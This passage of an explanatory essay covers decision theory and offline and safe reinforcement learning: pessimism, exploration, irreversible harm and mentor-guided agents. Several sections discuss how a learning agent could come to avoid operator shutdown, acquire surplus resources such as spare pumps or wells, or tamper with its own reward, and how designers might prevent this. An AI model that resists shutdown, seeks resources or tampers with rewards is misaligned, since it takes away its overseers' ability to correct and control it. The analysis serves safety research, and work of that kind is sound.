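Of the three savers compared earlier, only the logarithmic agent meets the condition. It meets it exactly, so better research doesn't change what it does today. The exponential and quadratic agents aren't prudent enough, so both would consume more today. If relative risk aversion is constant, the condition holds only when it is 1 or less. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates range from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares.

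In their simulations, a society with relative risk aversion of about ½ cuts its first-period consumption from 10 to 4 as research improves from uninformative to fairly good. If it can't remove the toxic stock faster than the stock decays, consumption falls below 2. With relative risk aversion of about 2, better research raises consumption when society can remove the stock, and can raise or lower it when society can't.

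Protective measures can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's point that a society that builds pollution controls, and then learns that pollution does little damage, can't instantly get its money back. That favours delaying the controls, and so polluting more in the meantime.

Their model fits harms that build up gradually and that an agent can respond to later by cutting back, but it fits a single disastrous act less well. Once the pipe-draining machine has filled a room with steam, opening the valve less next time won't undo the harm, so its problem is closer to the landowner's.

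### Agents that refuse free information

Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Such agents must satisfy independence, which means that if they prefer one lottery to another, they still prefer it after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) argues for a converse, that any agent that violates independence will sometimes refuse free information.

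Ahmed and Salow give an example based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100. The safe ticket pays $1 million whatever the number is. The bold ticket pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on 12 to 100. Many people prefer the safe ticket. But if both tickets pay nothing on 12 to 100, most people prefer the bold one. This pair of preferences violates independence, because the change affects both tickets equally.

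Suppose such a person can find out, before choosing, whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, both versions of the game offer the same choice between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If the person would then take the gamble, hearing the answer in the original game amounts to choosing the bold ticket, which they like less than the safe one, so they would rather not hear it. If they would take the sure million, they should refuse to hear the answer in the other version.

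Such a person might even pay a dollar not to hear. Critics take this as a sign of irrationality, but Ahmed and Salow doubt that it settles the matter. Drawing on Lara Buchak (2010), they note that partial evidence can mislead, and that an agent that dislikes risk more than expected utility theory allows might reasonably think the evidence isn't worth that danger. They also report her suggestion that refusing evidence seems odd because it is a failure in forming beliefs, even when it is a sensible way to act. Wakker admits that the argument for independence can look circular, because a defender can always blame a refusal on some hidden drawback.

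An agent that plans for the worst case can also be better off without new information. Such an agent accepts the earlier bet on a fair coin, which pays $10 on heads and costs $5 on tails. Suppose someone has also tossed a bent coin, which lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and offers to tell the agent whether the two coins landed the same way up. Whatever the answer, the chance that the fair coin landed heads is then either 20% or 80%, depending on which way the other coin is bent. The bet is now worth −$2 in the worst case, so the agent will refuse it. An agent that can foresee this will prefer not to be told. An agent that averages over the two possibilities still thinks the chance of heads is 50%, so it loses nothing by listening.

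Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) examines agents without exact probabilities. Ahmed and Salow note that some decision rules lead these agents to refuse free evidence, while others may preserve a weaker version of Good's theorem.

Even an agent that maximises expected utility can do worse by looking if its senses are imprecise. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 positions and a single hand, which the agent can read only to within one position. Bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win. Before looking, the agent rightly buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the agent bets on "even" and loses. Wherever the hand is, looking leads the agent to buy the losing bet. The example depends on the agent being unable to tell exactly what its own evidence is, which some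 philosophers think is impossible.

### When others can predict the agent

Information can also harm an agent if other people predict its behaviour. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would take without any evidence, and puts $1 in that box. Someone then hands you a note saying which box has the dollar, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. You will get the dollar if you don't read the note, but if you read it you will follow it, and your expected winnings will fall to 90 cents.

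Skyrms describes a case based on Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you also to take a second box containing $1,000. She offers you a look inside the closed box before you choose. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, recommends taking only the closed box when you can't look. Once you have looked, it recommends taking both, whatever you saw. If you look, the predictor will have foreseen that you would take both and left the closed box empty, so an agent that follows the theory refuses to look.

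This can happen without anyone reading minds. If criminals know that a firm never opens ransom letters, they have little reason to send any.

Wheeler reports the traditional view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem always involve a hidden downside to learning. This view works well for one of the examples in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapted from Bradley and Steele, in which you avoid finding out who the villain is before reading a crime novel because knowing would spoil the suspense. It is less helpful for the lottery tickets, where the only downside is that the person will later make a choice they dislike now.

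An agent in that position may not need to refuse the information if it can control how its later choice depends on the facts. Ahmed and Salow defend the weaker principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer, because a device can make the act depend on it. For example, the pipe-draining machine could fit a lock that releases the valve only when the pipe is cold. The principle also holds for the clock and the lottery tickets, because the agent is allowed to choose the same act for every answer. An agent that doesn't trust its own later choices therefore has a reason to acquire devices that will make them for it.

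## Should a learner favour or avoid the options it knows least about?

An agent often has to act to get information, and it usually ends up knowing much more about some options than others. Suppose the tank-filling machine can draw water from two pipes and scores each attempt between 0 and 1. It has 100 trials of pipe A, averaging 0.6, and only 4 trials of pipe B, averaging 0.5. Many learning algorithms choose between such options with one formula:

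score = average so far + α/√n

In the formula, n is the number of trials, and α determines whether the learner is an optimist that gives little-known options a bonus (positive α) or a pessimist that gives them a penalty (negative α). The adjustment shrinks as trials accumulate because an average of many results is more reliable, though halving the typical error takes four times as many trials. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use the formula to group optimists, pessimists and neutral learners into one family.

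| Learner | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (α = 1) | 0.7 | 1.0 | B |
| Neutral (α = 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Pessimist (α = −1) | 0.5 | 0.0 | A |

The size of α matters as well as its sign. An optimist with α below 0.25 would also choose A. The pessimist would choose A even if B's four trials had averaged 0.9.

### Learners that can try again

The optimist's choice makes sense if it will use the pipes many more times. Suppose B is worth 0.5 and its average stays there. The bonus shrinks with each trial, and after 25 trials in total B's score has fallen to 0.7, the same as A's. By then the optimist has used the worse pipe 21 more times and lost about 0.1 each time, or 2.1 in total. If B is instead worth 0.8, the optimist finds this out and gains 0.2 on every later attempt.

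The pessimist keeps using A, so it collects no more results from B and the penalty on B never shrinks. A learner that rates B too highly will try it and correct the mistake, which can't happen if it rates B too low.

Researchers call the optimist's scores upper confidence bounds because the bonus raises each average to the top of a range of plausible values. In standard versions, the bonus also grows very slowly with the total number of choices, so the learner eventually returns to an option it dropped after bad luck.

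Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter's optimistic agent applies the same idea to whole descriptions of the world. In the simplest version, the agent has a finite list of possible worlds, one of which is the true one, and every act in them has a definite result. The agent picks the world that promises the most reward and follows the best plan for it. If events match, it gets the reward it hoped for. If they don't, it strikes that world off and picks again. The list is finite, so the agent can be disappointed only a limited number of times. (It also has to survive each disappointment, which is a serious condition if some acts do irreversible harm.)

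### Learners that have only a record

In offline learning, the agent uses a fixed body of past data to choose a course of action and can't experiment first. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that nobody has an accurate simulator of patients, students or customers, and that a learner that experiments on real people can hurt them, especially early on. Hospitals and companies do have records of their normal work, which the agent can learn from instead.

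An optimistic learner that has only a record of past trials bears the risks of optimism without the benefit, because no later trial will correct its mistakes. Even a neutral learner, which picks the option with the highest average, tends to overvalue options with few trials. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 options, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The first option has a 99% chance of giving 1, and the record has 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others has a 1% chance and a single trial.

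About ten of the 999 poor options will have succeeded on their only trial, which gives them an average of 1. The chance that none did is about 4 in 100,000. The good option's average is almost certainly below 1, so the neutral learner nearly always picks a poor option, and its expected reward is 0.01 instead of 0.99. With a penalty of 1/√n, the good option scores about 0.98 and the lucky ones score 0, so the pessimist picks the good option. An optimist that could keep trying would also recover, because two failures are enough to bring a lucky option's score below the good one's.

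Some options' averages are too high by chance, and the learner tends to pick those options because their averages are high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation. If the noise is symmetric, any one option's average is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest average is probably too high.

Buckman and colleagues show that overestimating an option's average can do more harm than underestimating it. One large overestimate can be enough to cause a bad choice, while underestimates matter only if they leave no good option looking good. They add that good plans are rare in most real tasks, so a plan the learner overrates is probably a poor one.

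Tasks with several steps quickly produce far more than a thousand options. The simple grid in one of Buckman and colleagues' experiments has 64 squares and four possible moves from each, so there are 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, fixed policies. No record could contain a fair test of them all.

### What the penalty guarantees

A short argument shows how pessimism helps. Let b be the penalty on an option, and suppose the penalties are large enough that every option's true value lies within b of its average. The option that the pessimist chooses is then worth at least its score. That score is at least as high as the best option's score, and the best option's score is at most 2b below its true value. So

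loss from choosing pessimistically ≤ 2 × the penalty on the best option

If the best option has 100 trials and the penalty is 1/√n, the pessimist loses at most 0.2, however many barely tested options there are. If the best option has only 4 trials, the limit rises to 1, which is no guarantee for scores between 0 and 1.

Jin and colleagues prove the same kind of result for tasks with many steps. Their algorithm subtracts the bonus that optimistic algorithms add for exploration from the estimated value of each action in each situation. The loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the *best* policy would meet. The record therefore has to cover one good policy well, but can contain almost nothing about the others. If it covers the best policy, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs, in the class of problems they study most closely.

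Without pessimism, the usual guarantees require data on every policy the learner might choose. Jiang and Xie point out that this can be hopeless. A task with two choices at each of 20 steps has over a million paths to cover if every sequence leads somewhere different. They also show that a pessimist doesn't strictly need data on the best policy, because the same argument guarantees it will do nearly as well as any other policy the data covers well.

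A penalty for uncertainty changes the learner's choice only if it differs between options. Subtracting 0.5 from every option's estimated value lowers the estimates but leaves their ranking the same. For the same reason, pessimism doesn't restrain a learner that has equally little data on every option.

Pessimism also differs from imitation. Buckman and colleagues describe a record with a few expert runs and a large number of random ones. An imitator copies the mixture and does badly, whereas a pessimist can use the random runs as evidence about what works and depart from common practice wherever the data are good enough. Algorithms that instead penalise any departure from the recorded behaviour can keep repeating bad behaviour even after unlimited data have shown that something else is better.

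### Three rules with the same worst case

In one class of problems, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve much on the pessimist's worst-case guarantee. Xiao and colleagues show that the same can be true of rival methods' guarantees, so the result does not settle the case for pessimism. They study a single choice from a fixed record, as with the two pipes, and measure how far, on average, the chosen option's true value falls short of the best option's.

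For given numbers of trials, they prove that every rule can lose an amount that depends mainly on the least-tested option and shrinks as one over the square root of its trials. They also prove that the worst-case losses of optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all within a slowly growing factor of this amount, as long as the optimism or pessimism isn't too strong. A pessimist does worst when the best option has hardly any trials, and an optimist does worst when a bad option has hardly any. These worst cases are about equally bad, so comparing them doesn't tell us which rule to use.

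Which rule works best depends on the problem. Pessimism does well when the record has plenty of trials of at least one good option, while optimism does well when the record has plenty of trials of all the bad ones, because the learner then has good reason to prefer something else. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism performed best when one good option had many trials and the rest had few, even if that option was only the tenth best. Optimism performed best when the best option, or the best ten, had few trials and all the others had many.

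This gives pessimism an advantage when there are many options. Suppose someone picks five out of ten options at random and tests them heavily. Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimism has the better guarantee for at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. The only possible exception is when the five tested options are the five worst. In their simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100% as the number of options grew. With two options, each rule did best half the time.

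People seldom choose what to test at random, though. Skilled workers leave records full of good options, which makes the case for avoiding unfamiliar options even stronger. A record of everything that failed before a company abandoned a project would favour trying unfamiliar options instead.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable result on every problem. The proof compares two problems, one in which A is better and one in which B is better by the same margin. A rule that favours A makes fewer mistakes in the first problem and more in the second. With more data, mistakes become rarer under all the rules but at different rates, so the ratio between the rules' losses grows without limit.

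One proposed way to separate the rules is to divide each loss by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when the learner already knows which option is best. By this standard, pessimism is close to optimal, while optimistic and neutral rules can do arbitrarily badly. The example with a thousand options shows why. If we take 1/√n as a rough measure of difficulty, where n is the number of trials of the good option, then 10,000 trials give a difficulty of 0.01. The neutral learner loses 0.98, which is 98 times the difficulty. If instead the good option has one trial and every bad one has 10,000, a pessimist picks a bad option and also loses 0.98, but the difficulty is 1, so the ratio is only about 1.

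The new standard penalises a learner heavily for missing an opportunity that the record describes well, but little, if at all, for missing one that the record barely describes. That is reasonable for someone who has to defend a decision from the evidence, but less so for someone who only wants the best outcome, since the amount of data on an opportunity doesn't change its value. The result therefore does more to explain what pessimism is good for than to prove that a learner should be pessimistic.

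Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, accept that pessimism may have no special role in offline learning, but find a use for it in an unusual setting. Their learner acts repeatedly but never sees its own rewards, only those of someone else who chooses by a fixed rule. The learner shrinks its reward estimates towards zero for acts that the other person rarely takes. If the other person takes an act 1% of the time, an adjustment of 0.01 halves its estimated reward on average, while the estimate for an act taken half the time falls by only about 2%. With this adjustment, how far the learner falls short of any given policy depends on how often the other person takes the acts that policy prescribes.

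Having many turns therefore isn't enough to justify optimism. This learner could choose an unfamiliar option a thousand times and know no more about it than before. Optimism is useful when trying an option teaches the learner about it.

### Averaging without a penalty

Ni and colleagues test a learner that trains only on a record but can still learn a little once it starts work. In the two-lever experiment described earlier, each agent had 100 pulls, so the heavily penalised agent could expect 50 rewards from the familiar lever. Suppose the averaging agent spends ten pulls on the unknown lever before settling on the better one. It can expect 2 fewer rewards than the penalised agent if the unknown lever pays 30% of the time, and 30 more if it pays 80% of the time.

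For harder tasks, the method trains 100 models of the world on the recorded data. Each simulated run uses one model throughout, and the agent has a memory, so it learns to work out from experience which world it is in. The agent maximises its average reward across the models, with no penalty for unfamiliar actions.

Without the penalty, the learner can overvalue options again. A learner usually simulates a few steps and then adds a guess about all later rewards, and most of the exaggeration comes from that guess. Ni and colleagues found that much longer simulations help, because discounting makes the final guess count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a guess that comes after 500 steps keeps less than 1% of its weight. When the researchers shortened the simulations, scores often fell to almost nothing.

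They tried the method on 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks, including walking, handling objects and finding a way through a maze, and compared it with leading penalised methods.

| Record | Datasets | Datasets where the method was among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The averaging method set new records on 7 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its average score on the main group of walking tasks was 80.1, against 83.6 for the best penalised method. In the mazes it scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best rival that also learns a model of the world. Averaging therefore looks most useful when the data contain poor or fairly varied behaviour, and least useful when they contain decent behaviour within a narrow range.

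Adding a small penalty to the method made little difference to the average score on the walking tasks, but the heaviest penalty lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. A penalty could still help on individual tasks, and a suitable one raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on a medium-quality record of a hopping robot.

These results don't show that a learner can do without caution, because the method still cuts off a simulated run when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the record. This keeps the run from straying too far from the data. The researchers also tuned the method by checking its performance in the real task, which is common in this field but impossible for a learner that has only a record. They recommend bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

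### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can affect behaviour so strongly that the reward hardly matters. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on records of the same hopping robot, whose task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Agents trained on these wrong rewards often hopped better than the policy that had produced the records, and better than agents trained to imitate that policy. In some cases they beat agents trained on the true rewards.

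A pessimist scores anything outside the record as very bad, so it tries to stay inside the record for as long as it can. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct, though the agent is only trying to keep its situation familiar. If every recorded step is worth 0 and everything else is worth less than 0, the best plan is never to leave the record. Copying recorded acts one at a time doesn't achieve this, because runs that ended in a fall also began with recorded acts. The pessimist looks further ahead and avoids acts that lead to where the record ends.

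The other part of the explanation is that a recorded run stops when the robot falls, so the long runs are mostly the good ones. An agent that aims only to stay within the recorded data therefore has to keep hopping.

They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and the effect depended heavily on the data. It was strong where longer episodes scored higher or where experts had produced the data. It was weaker when the data mixed several kinds of behaviour, because the agent could stay within the data in many ways and needed a good reward to choose between them. On a running task where every episode lasted exactly 1,000 steps, wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation, unless the data came from experts.

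This suggests one reason why penalties sometimes help so much. A penalty nearly doubled the score of Ni and colleagues' method on a hopping record from a dataset where a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so part of the benefit may come from the way the runs ended. Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as true ones, to measure how much of their success comes from the data alone.

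The effect can also make an agent safer. In another experiment, researchers deleted every step that had incurred a safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. The resulting agents did about as well as those trained with the best specialised safety methods, and mostly kept safety costs low, except in tasks that involved moving in a circle.

Not every method for keeping an agent near its data has this effect. Jiang and Xie criticise a common penalty based on the logarithm of the ratio between an act's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. If an agent doubles the probability of an act at each of 20 steps, the whole sequence becomes about a million times likelier, but the penalties add up to only about 14. They report that researchers working on language models have also found that such penalties alone are not enough to keep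 a trained policy within its data.

### When the familiar thing is to take more

A learner that stays close to its data will be restrained only if the agents in the data were restrained. Suppose the tank-filling machine has a record of 900 runs in which earlier machines took a spare pump before they started, with an average score of 0.9. In four other runs, the machine filled the tank with what it had, and the average score was 1. A pessimist that subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of runs, gives taking the pump 0.87 and doing without it 0.5, so it takes the pump. A neutral learner or an optimist would do without it. Li and colleagues warn more generally that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

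Pessimism could still limit *how much* the machine takes. If no earlier machine held more than three pumps, holding a fourth is unfamiliar, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will stop at three. This works only if the agent's description of its situation includes the number of pumps, because otherwise the agent can't distinguish taking the fourth pump from taking the first.

How runs end could matter even more. Suppose operators often switched the earlier machines off, and the record stops at those points. A pessimistic agent would then treat being switched off as leaving the record, as the hopping robot treated falling. If machines that held more equipment ran longer before anyone stopped them, the agent would have a reason to copy them, even if its reward had nothing to do with equipment.

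The designers can prevent this by recording a shutdown as a state the machine can stay in. Li and colleagues did something similar in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. Touching the lava ended a run early, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic agent therefore headed for the key whichever of the three wrong rewards it had.

They could also remove acquisitive steps from the record, as the safety experiment removed unsafe ones. But these steps must first be identified, which is harder than spotting a fall, because taking one spare pump may be sensible while taking a fortieth may not be. The remaining data must also contain some way to finish the job. If every recorded machine that filled its tank took a spare pump first, deleting those steps leaves a pessimistic learner with no familiar way to fill a tank.

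## Does planning for the worst case keep an agent out of irreversible harm?

A pessimist that learns only from a record can't do damage while it is learning, but an agent that learns by acting can, and some of that damage may be permanent. The optimist with two pipes lost a little each time it tried the worse one, then went back to the better one. If the unfamiliar pipe had carried steam and wrecked the machine, the optimist could not have tried again.

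Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest case of this problem "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions and can't undo either. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always recover, either because somebody resets it or because it can get from any situation to any other (ergodicity). That assumption is fair for a chess program, which can start a new game, but poor for a surgical robot, which can permanently injure a patient.

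### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They study agents that, in any world a computer could simulate, eventually do about as well as possible *from wherever they then are*. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because nothing it could do there would be better. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated if no course of action in the real world brings almost perfect reward for ever.

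Suppose an agent has tried a risky action nine times and never tries it again. In some possible world, everything so far has happened just as in the real one, but a tenth attempt would bring perfect reward forever. An agent that has to do well in every possible world can't ignore that one, so it can't stop at nine attempts, or at any other number. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. It escapes destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent with no way left to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

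One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. Not jumping was a mistake by the theorem's standard, which is a good reason to reject that standard.

An agent that maximises its average reward over the worlds it considers possible can stop experimenting. Suppose, as in an example from Cohen and colleagues, that one button always pays 0.5. A second button has a 50% chance of never paying; otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second button already works, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second button once and going back if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59. This is more than the 0.5 from the first button, so the agent tries it. If it presses the second button at step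 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the button will never work. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent goes back to the first button and stops trying the second.

### Trying nothing new

An agent can also give up before trying anything. AIXI is an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable world and maximises its expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that an unlucky choice of starting probabilities can make it follow any computable rule of behaviour, however bad.

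Suppose the agent assigns 91% probability to a world where breaking the rule once means zero reward forever, and 9% to all other worlds combined. Rewards never exceed 1, so breaking the rule has an expected value of at most 0.09, and the agent obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It never discovers its mistake, because the world that punishes disobedience looks the same as the others to an agent that obeys. If the rule predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, the agent scores one third forever, when it could score one half by guessing.

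The imagined punishment keeps the agent following its rule, whether that rule is to do nothing or to take over another well every week. It can therefore make an agent permanently acquisitive as easily as permanently passive.

Leike and Hutter call these starting probabilities unnatural, and a designer would be unlikely to choose them on purpose, but Leike and Hutter also describe a failed attempt to define natural ones. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. But Thompson sampling is one of the methods that lead to destruction or incapacitation in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Agents that form beliefs in the same way can therefore be reckless or paralysed, depending on their starting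 beliefs and how much exploration their designers add.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent to avoid both problems. It distrusts anything new, but it has a mentor who can try new things on its behalf. The mentor may be a person or a program that people already trust. The agent applies the worst-case rule to its most probable world-models, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β. A plan's pessimistic value is how well it would do in the least favourable of those models, and the agent prefers the plan for which this value is highest.

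Before acting on that plan, the agent decides whether to ask for help. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this estimate exceeds the plan's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0, the mentor chooses the next action.

For example, suppose a pumping machine can expand by taking over a second well, or stay put. Staying put is worth 0.6 in both of the worlds it considers possible. It gives probability 0.9 to world A, where expanding is worth 1, and 0.1 to world B, where the second well floods the site and expanding is worth 0. A machine that averages over both worlds expands, because expanding is worth 0.9 on average. With β at 0.8, the pessimist keeps only world A, so it expands too. With β at 0.95, it keeps both worlds, and it stays put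 because expanding is worth 0 at worst.

Suppose the cautious machine is sure that its mentor would expand, and that the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the machine draws world A, the mentor's result beats the pessimistic value by 0.4, which exceeds the margin a fifth of the time. The machine hands over the choice with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. If the mentor then expands and all goes well, the machine can rule out world B. If the site floods, the mentor has caused a disaster that the machine's caution didn't prevent.

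Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the act that causes it. This holds for any event that a program could detect within the computing limits set for the agent's world-models, even one the designers never thought of.

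The proof relies on a punishment much like the one that paralysed AIXI. For any such event, the agent's models include a copy of the real world that behaves identically until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until then, no evidence can favour the real world over the copy. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the copy among its models, every plan that causes the event has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

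The required β can be very high. The chance that the agent breaks a given precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability that the agent gave the copy at the start. If w is one in 100,000, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, and β must be 0.9999999 to limit the risk to 1%. The designers can improve the guarantee by letting the mentor choose every act for a while, so that the agent starts with better beliefs.

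The theorem applies to acquisitiveness. If nobody has ever taken over a second well, a sufficiently pessimistic machine has no reason to do so, even as a means to something else. Cohen and Hutter make a similar, informal argument about agents that tamper with their own rewards. The agent with the camera tested whether its reward followed the real number or whatever number the camera saw. A pessimistic agent that took both possibilities seriously would not run the test, because tampering would be worth little if the reward followed the real number. They say this argument needs more rigour before anyone relies on it.

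### What the guarantee costs

The agent's models of the world have to include the true one, and its models of the mentor have to include how the mentor actually behaves. A model class large enough to make this likely also makes the agent's calculations impossible to carry out. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. Their performance results also put no limit on how long the agent may take to match its mentor.

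A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between acts worth 1 and ½, the agent learns to choose the better act more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to do modestly better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that their own evidence makes 99% certain. But such an agent would also avoid *good* things that have never happened before, such as curing a disease for the first time, unless the mentor took the decisive step.

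Cruder kinds of pessimism can lose much more reward. Cohen and Hutter describe a learner from 1994 that assumes the worst possible *outcome* of every act. They report Gaskett's 2003 finding that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. For example, if a pump earns 1 when it runs but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down and earning nothing, this learner values running it at 0 and would rather leave it idle for a reward of 0.1.

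Another approach, called robust planning, estimates the odds of each outcome and plans for the worst odds within a margin of error. It is far less wasteful, but it needs fairly good estimates for every situation. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent could get those estimates only by observing every kind of failure it is trying to avoid.

### When staying put is the danger

The pessimistic pumping machine stayed put because expanding was disastrous in one of the worlds it considered. If the machine's own well is instead about to run dry in world B, staying put is worth 0 there and expanding is worth 0.5. The machine with β at 0.95 then expands, because expanding is worth at least 0.5 in either world and staying put could be worth nothing.

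The machine that averages also expands in this case, so pessimism hasn't changed the choice. It would if expanding were slightly worse than staying put in world A, perhaps because the second well is a nuisance to maintain. Averaging then gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for staying put and 0.5 for expanding, so the averaging machine stays put while the pessimistic one expands.

| What could go wrong | World A (0.9): expand, stay | World B (0.1): expand, stay | Averaging | β = 0.8 | β = 0.95 |
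|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding floods the site | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 | Expands | Expands | Stays put |
| The old well runs dry | 1, 0.6 | 0.5, 0 | Expands | Expands | Expands |
| The old well runs dry, and the new one is a nuisance | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0 | Stays put | Stays put | Expands |

Planning for the worst case restrains an agent from acquiring resources only if the worst case comes from acquiring them. If it comes from having too few, the same rule makes the agent build up reserves against dangers that an agent that averages over the possible outcomes would accept. For example, an agent guarding its reward against a comet strike would not acquire less by planning for the worst case.

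A machine may also consider both dangers likely enough to plan for. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood and a 10% chance that its own well runs dry, then with β at 0.95 it keeps both worlds, and either choice could be worth 0. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor in that situation. Without a mentor, the worst-case rule gives it no reason to prefer either choice.

What counts as unfamiliar depends on past behaviour, as it does for learners that have only a record. The theorem about precedents applies to stopping as well as to taking more. If a sufficiently pessimistic machine has taken over a well every week, it would not stop without a precedent for stopping. If it already has 99 wells, it would also not take a hundredth without a precedent for holding 100, and it would have to ask its mentor.

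### Keeping a way back

An agent can also protect itself by making sure it can return. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) have the user set a safety level, such as 90%. A plan is safe if an agent recalled partway through would have at least that chance, on average, of getting back to where it started. The agent picks the safe plan that explores the most.

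To be sure of getting back, an agent must know which route works. Suppose a rover knows that exactly one of two tracks leads out of a valley, but not which, and will get stuck if it takes the wrong one. Although there is a way out, the rover has only a 50% chance of taking it. An agent also can't just avoid a list of dangerous places, because whether a place is safe can depend on the agent's plan.

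Finding out whether any plan is safe in this sense is NP-hard, so nobody has a fast method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that runs quickly, so their agent sometimes rejects safe plans. In one small example, the test overestimated the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two.

The test was a simulation based on real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in its uncertainty about the heights.

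| Required chance of getting back | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore helped exploration, but among the cautious rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more. No plan met a 100% safety requirement. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. Its agent starts from places it knows to be safe and gradually adds to them.

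A machine that is always able to return to where it started can still do permanent harm, such as emptying a neighbour's well. Its designers could require it to be able to restore the well too, but they would then have to list everything that matters, which Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't require. Requiring the machine to be able to return can also encourage it to acquire resources, since spare fuel and a tow cable both improve its chance of getting back.

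### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues respond to their own theorem with an agent called Mentee. It maximises average reward and leaves all exploration to a mentor, whom it asks more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with dangers, it did better than both its mentor and the agents that try everything.

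Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who chooses acts to one who only vetoes the agent's choices. People avoid some dangerous sequences of acts because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, but they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed them. Mentee isn't a pessimist, though, so when it isn't asking for help, it would take over the second well despite a 10% risk of flooding the site.

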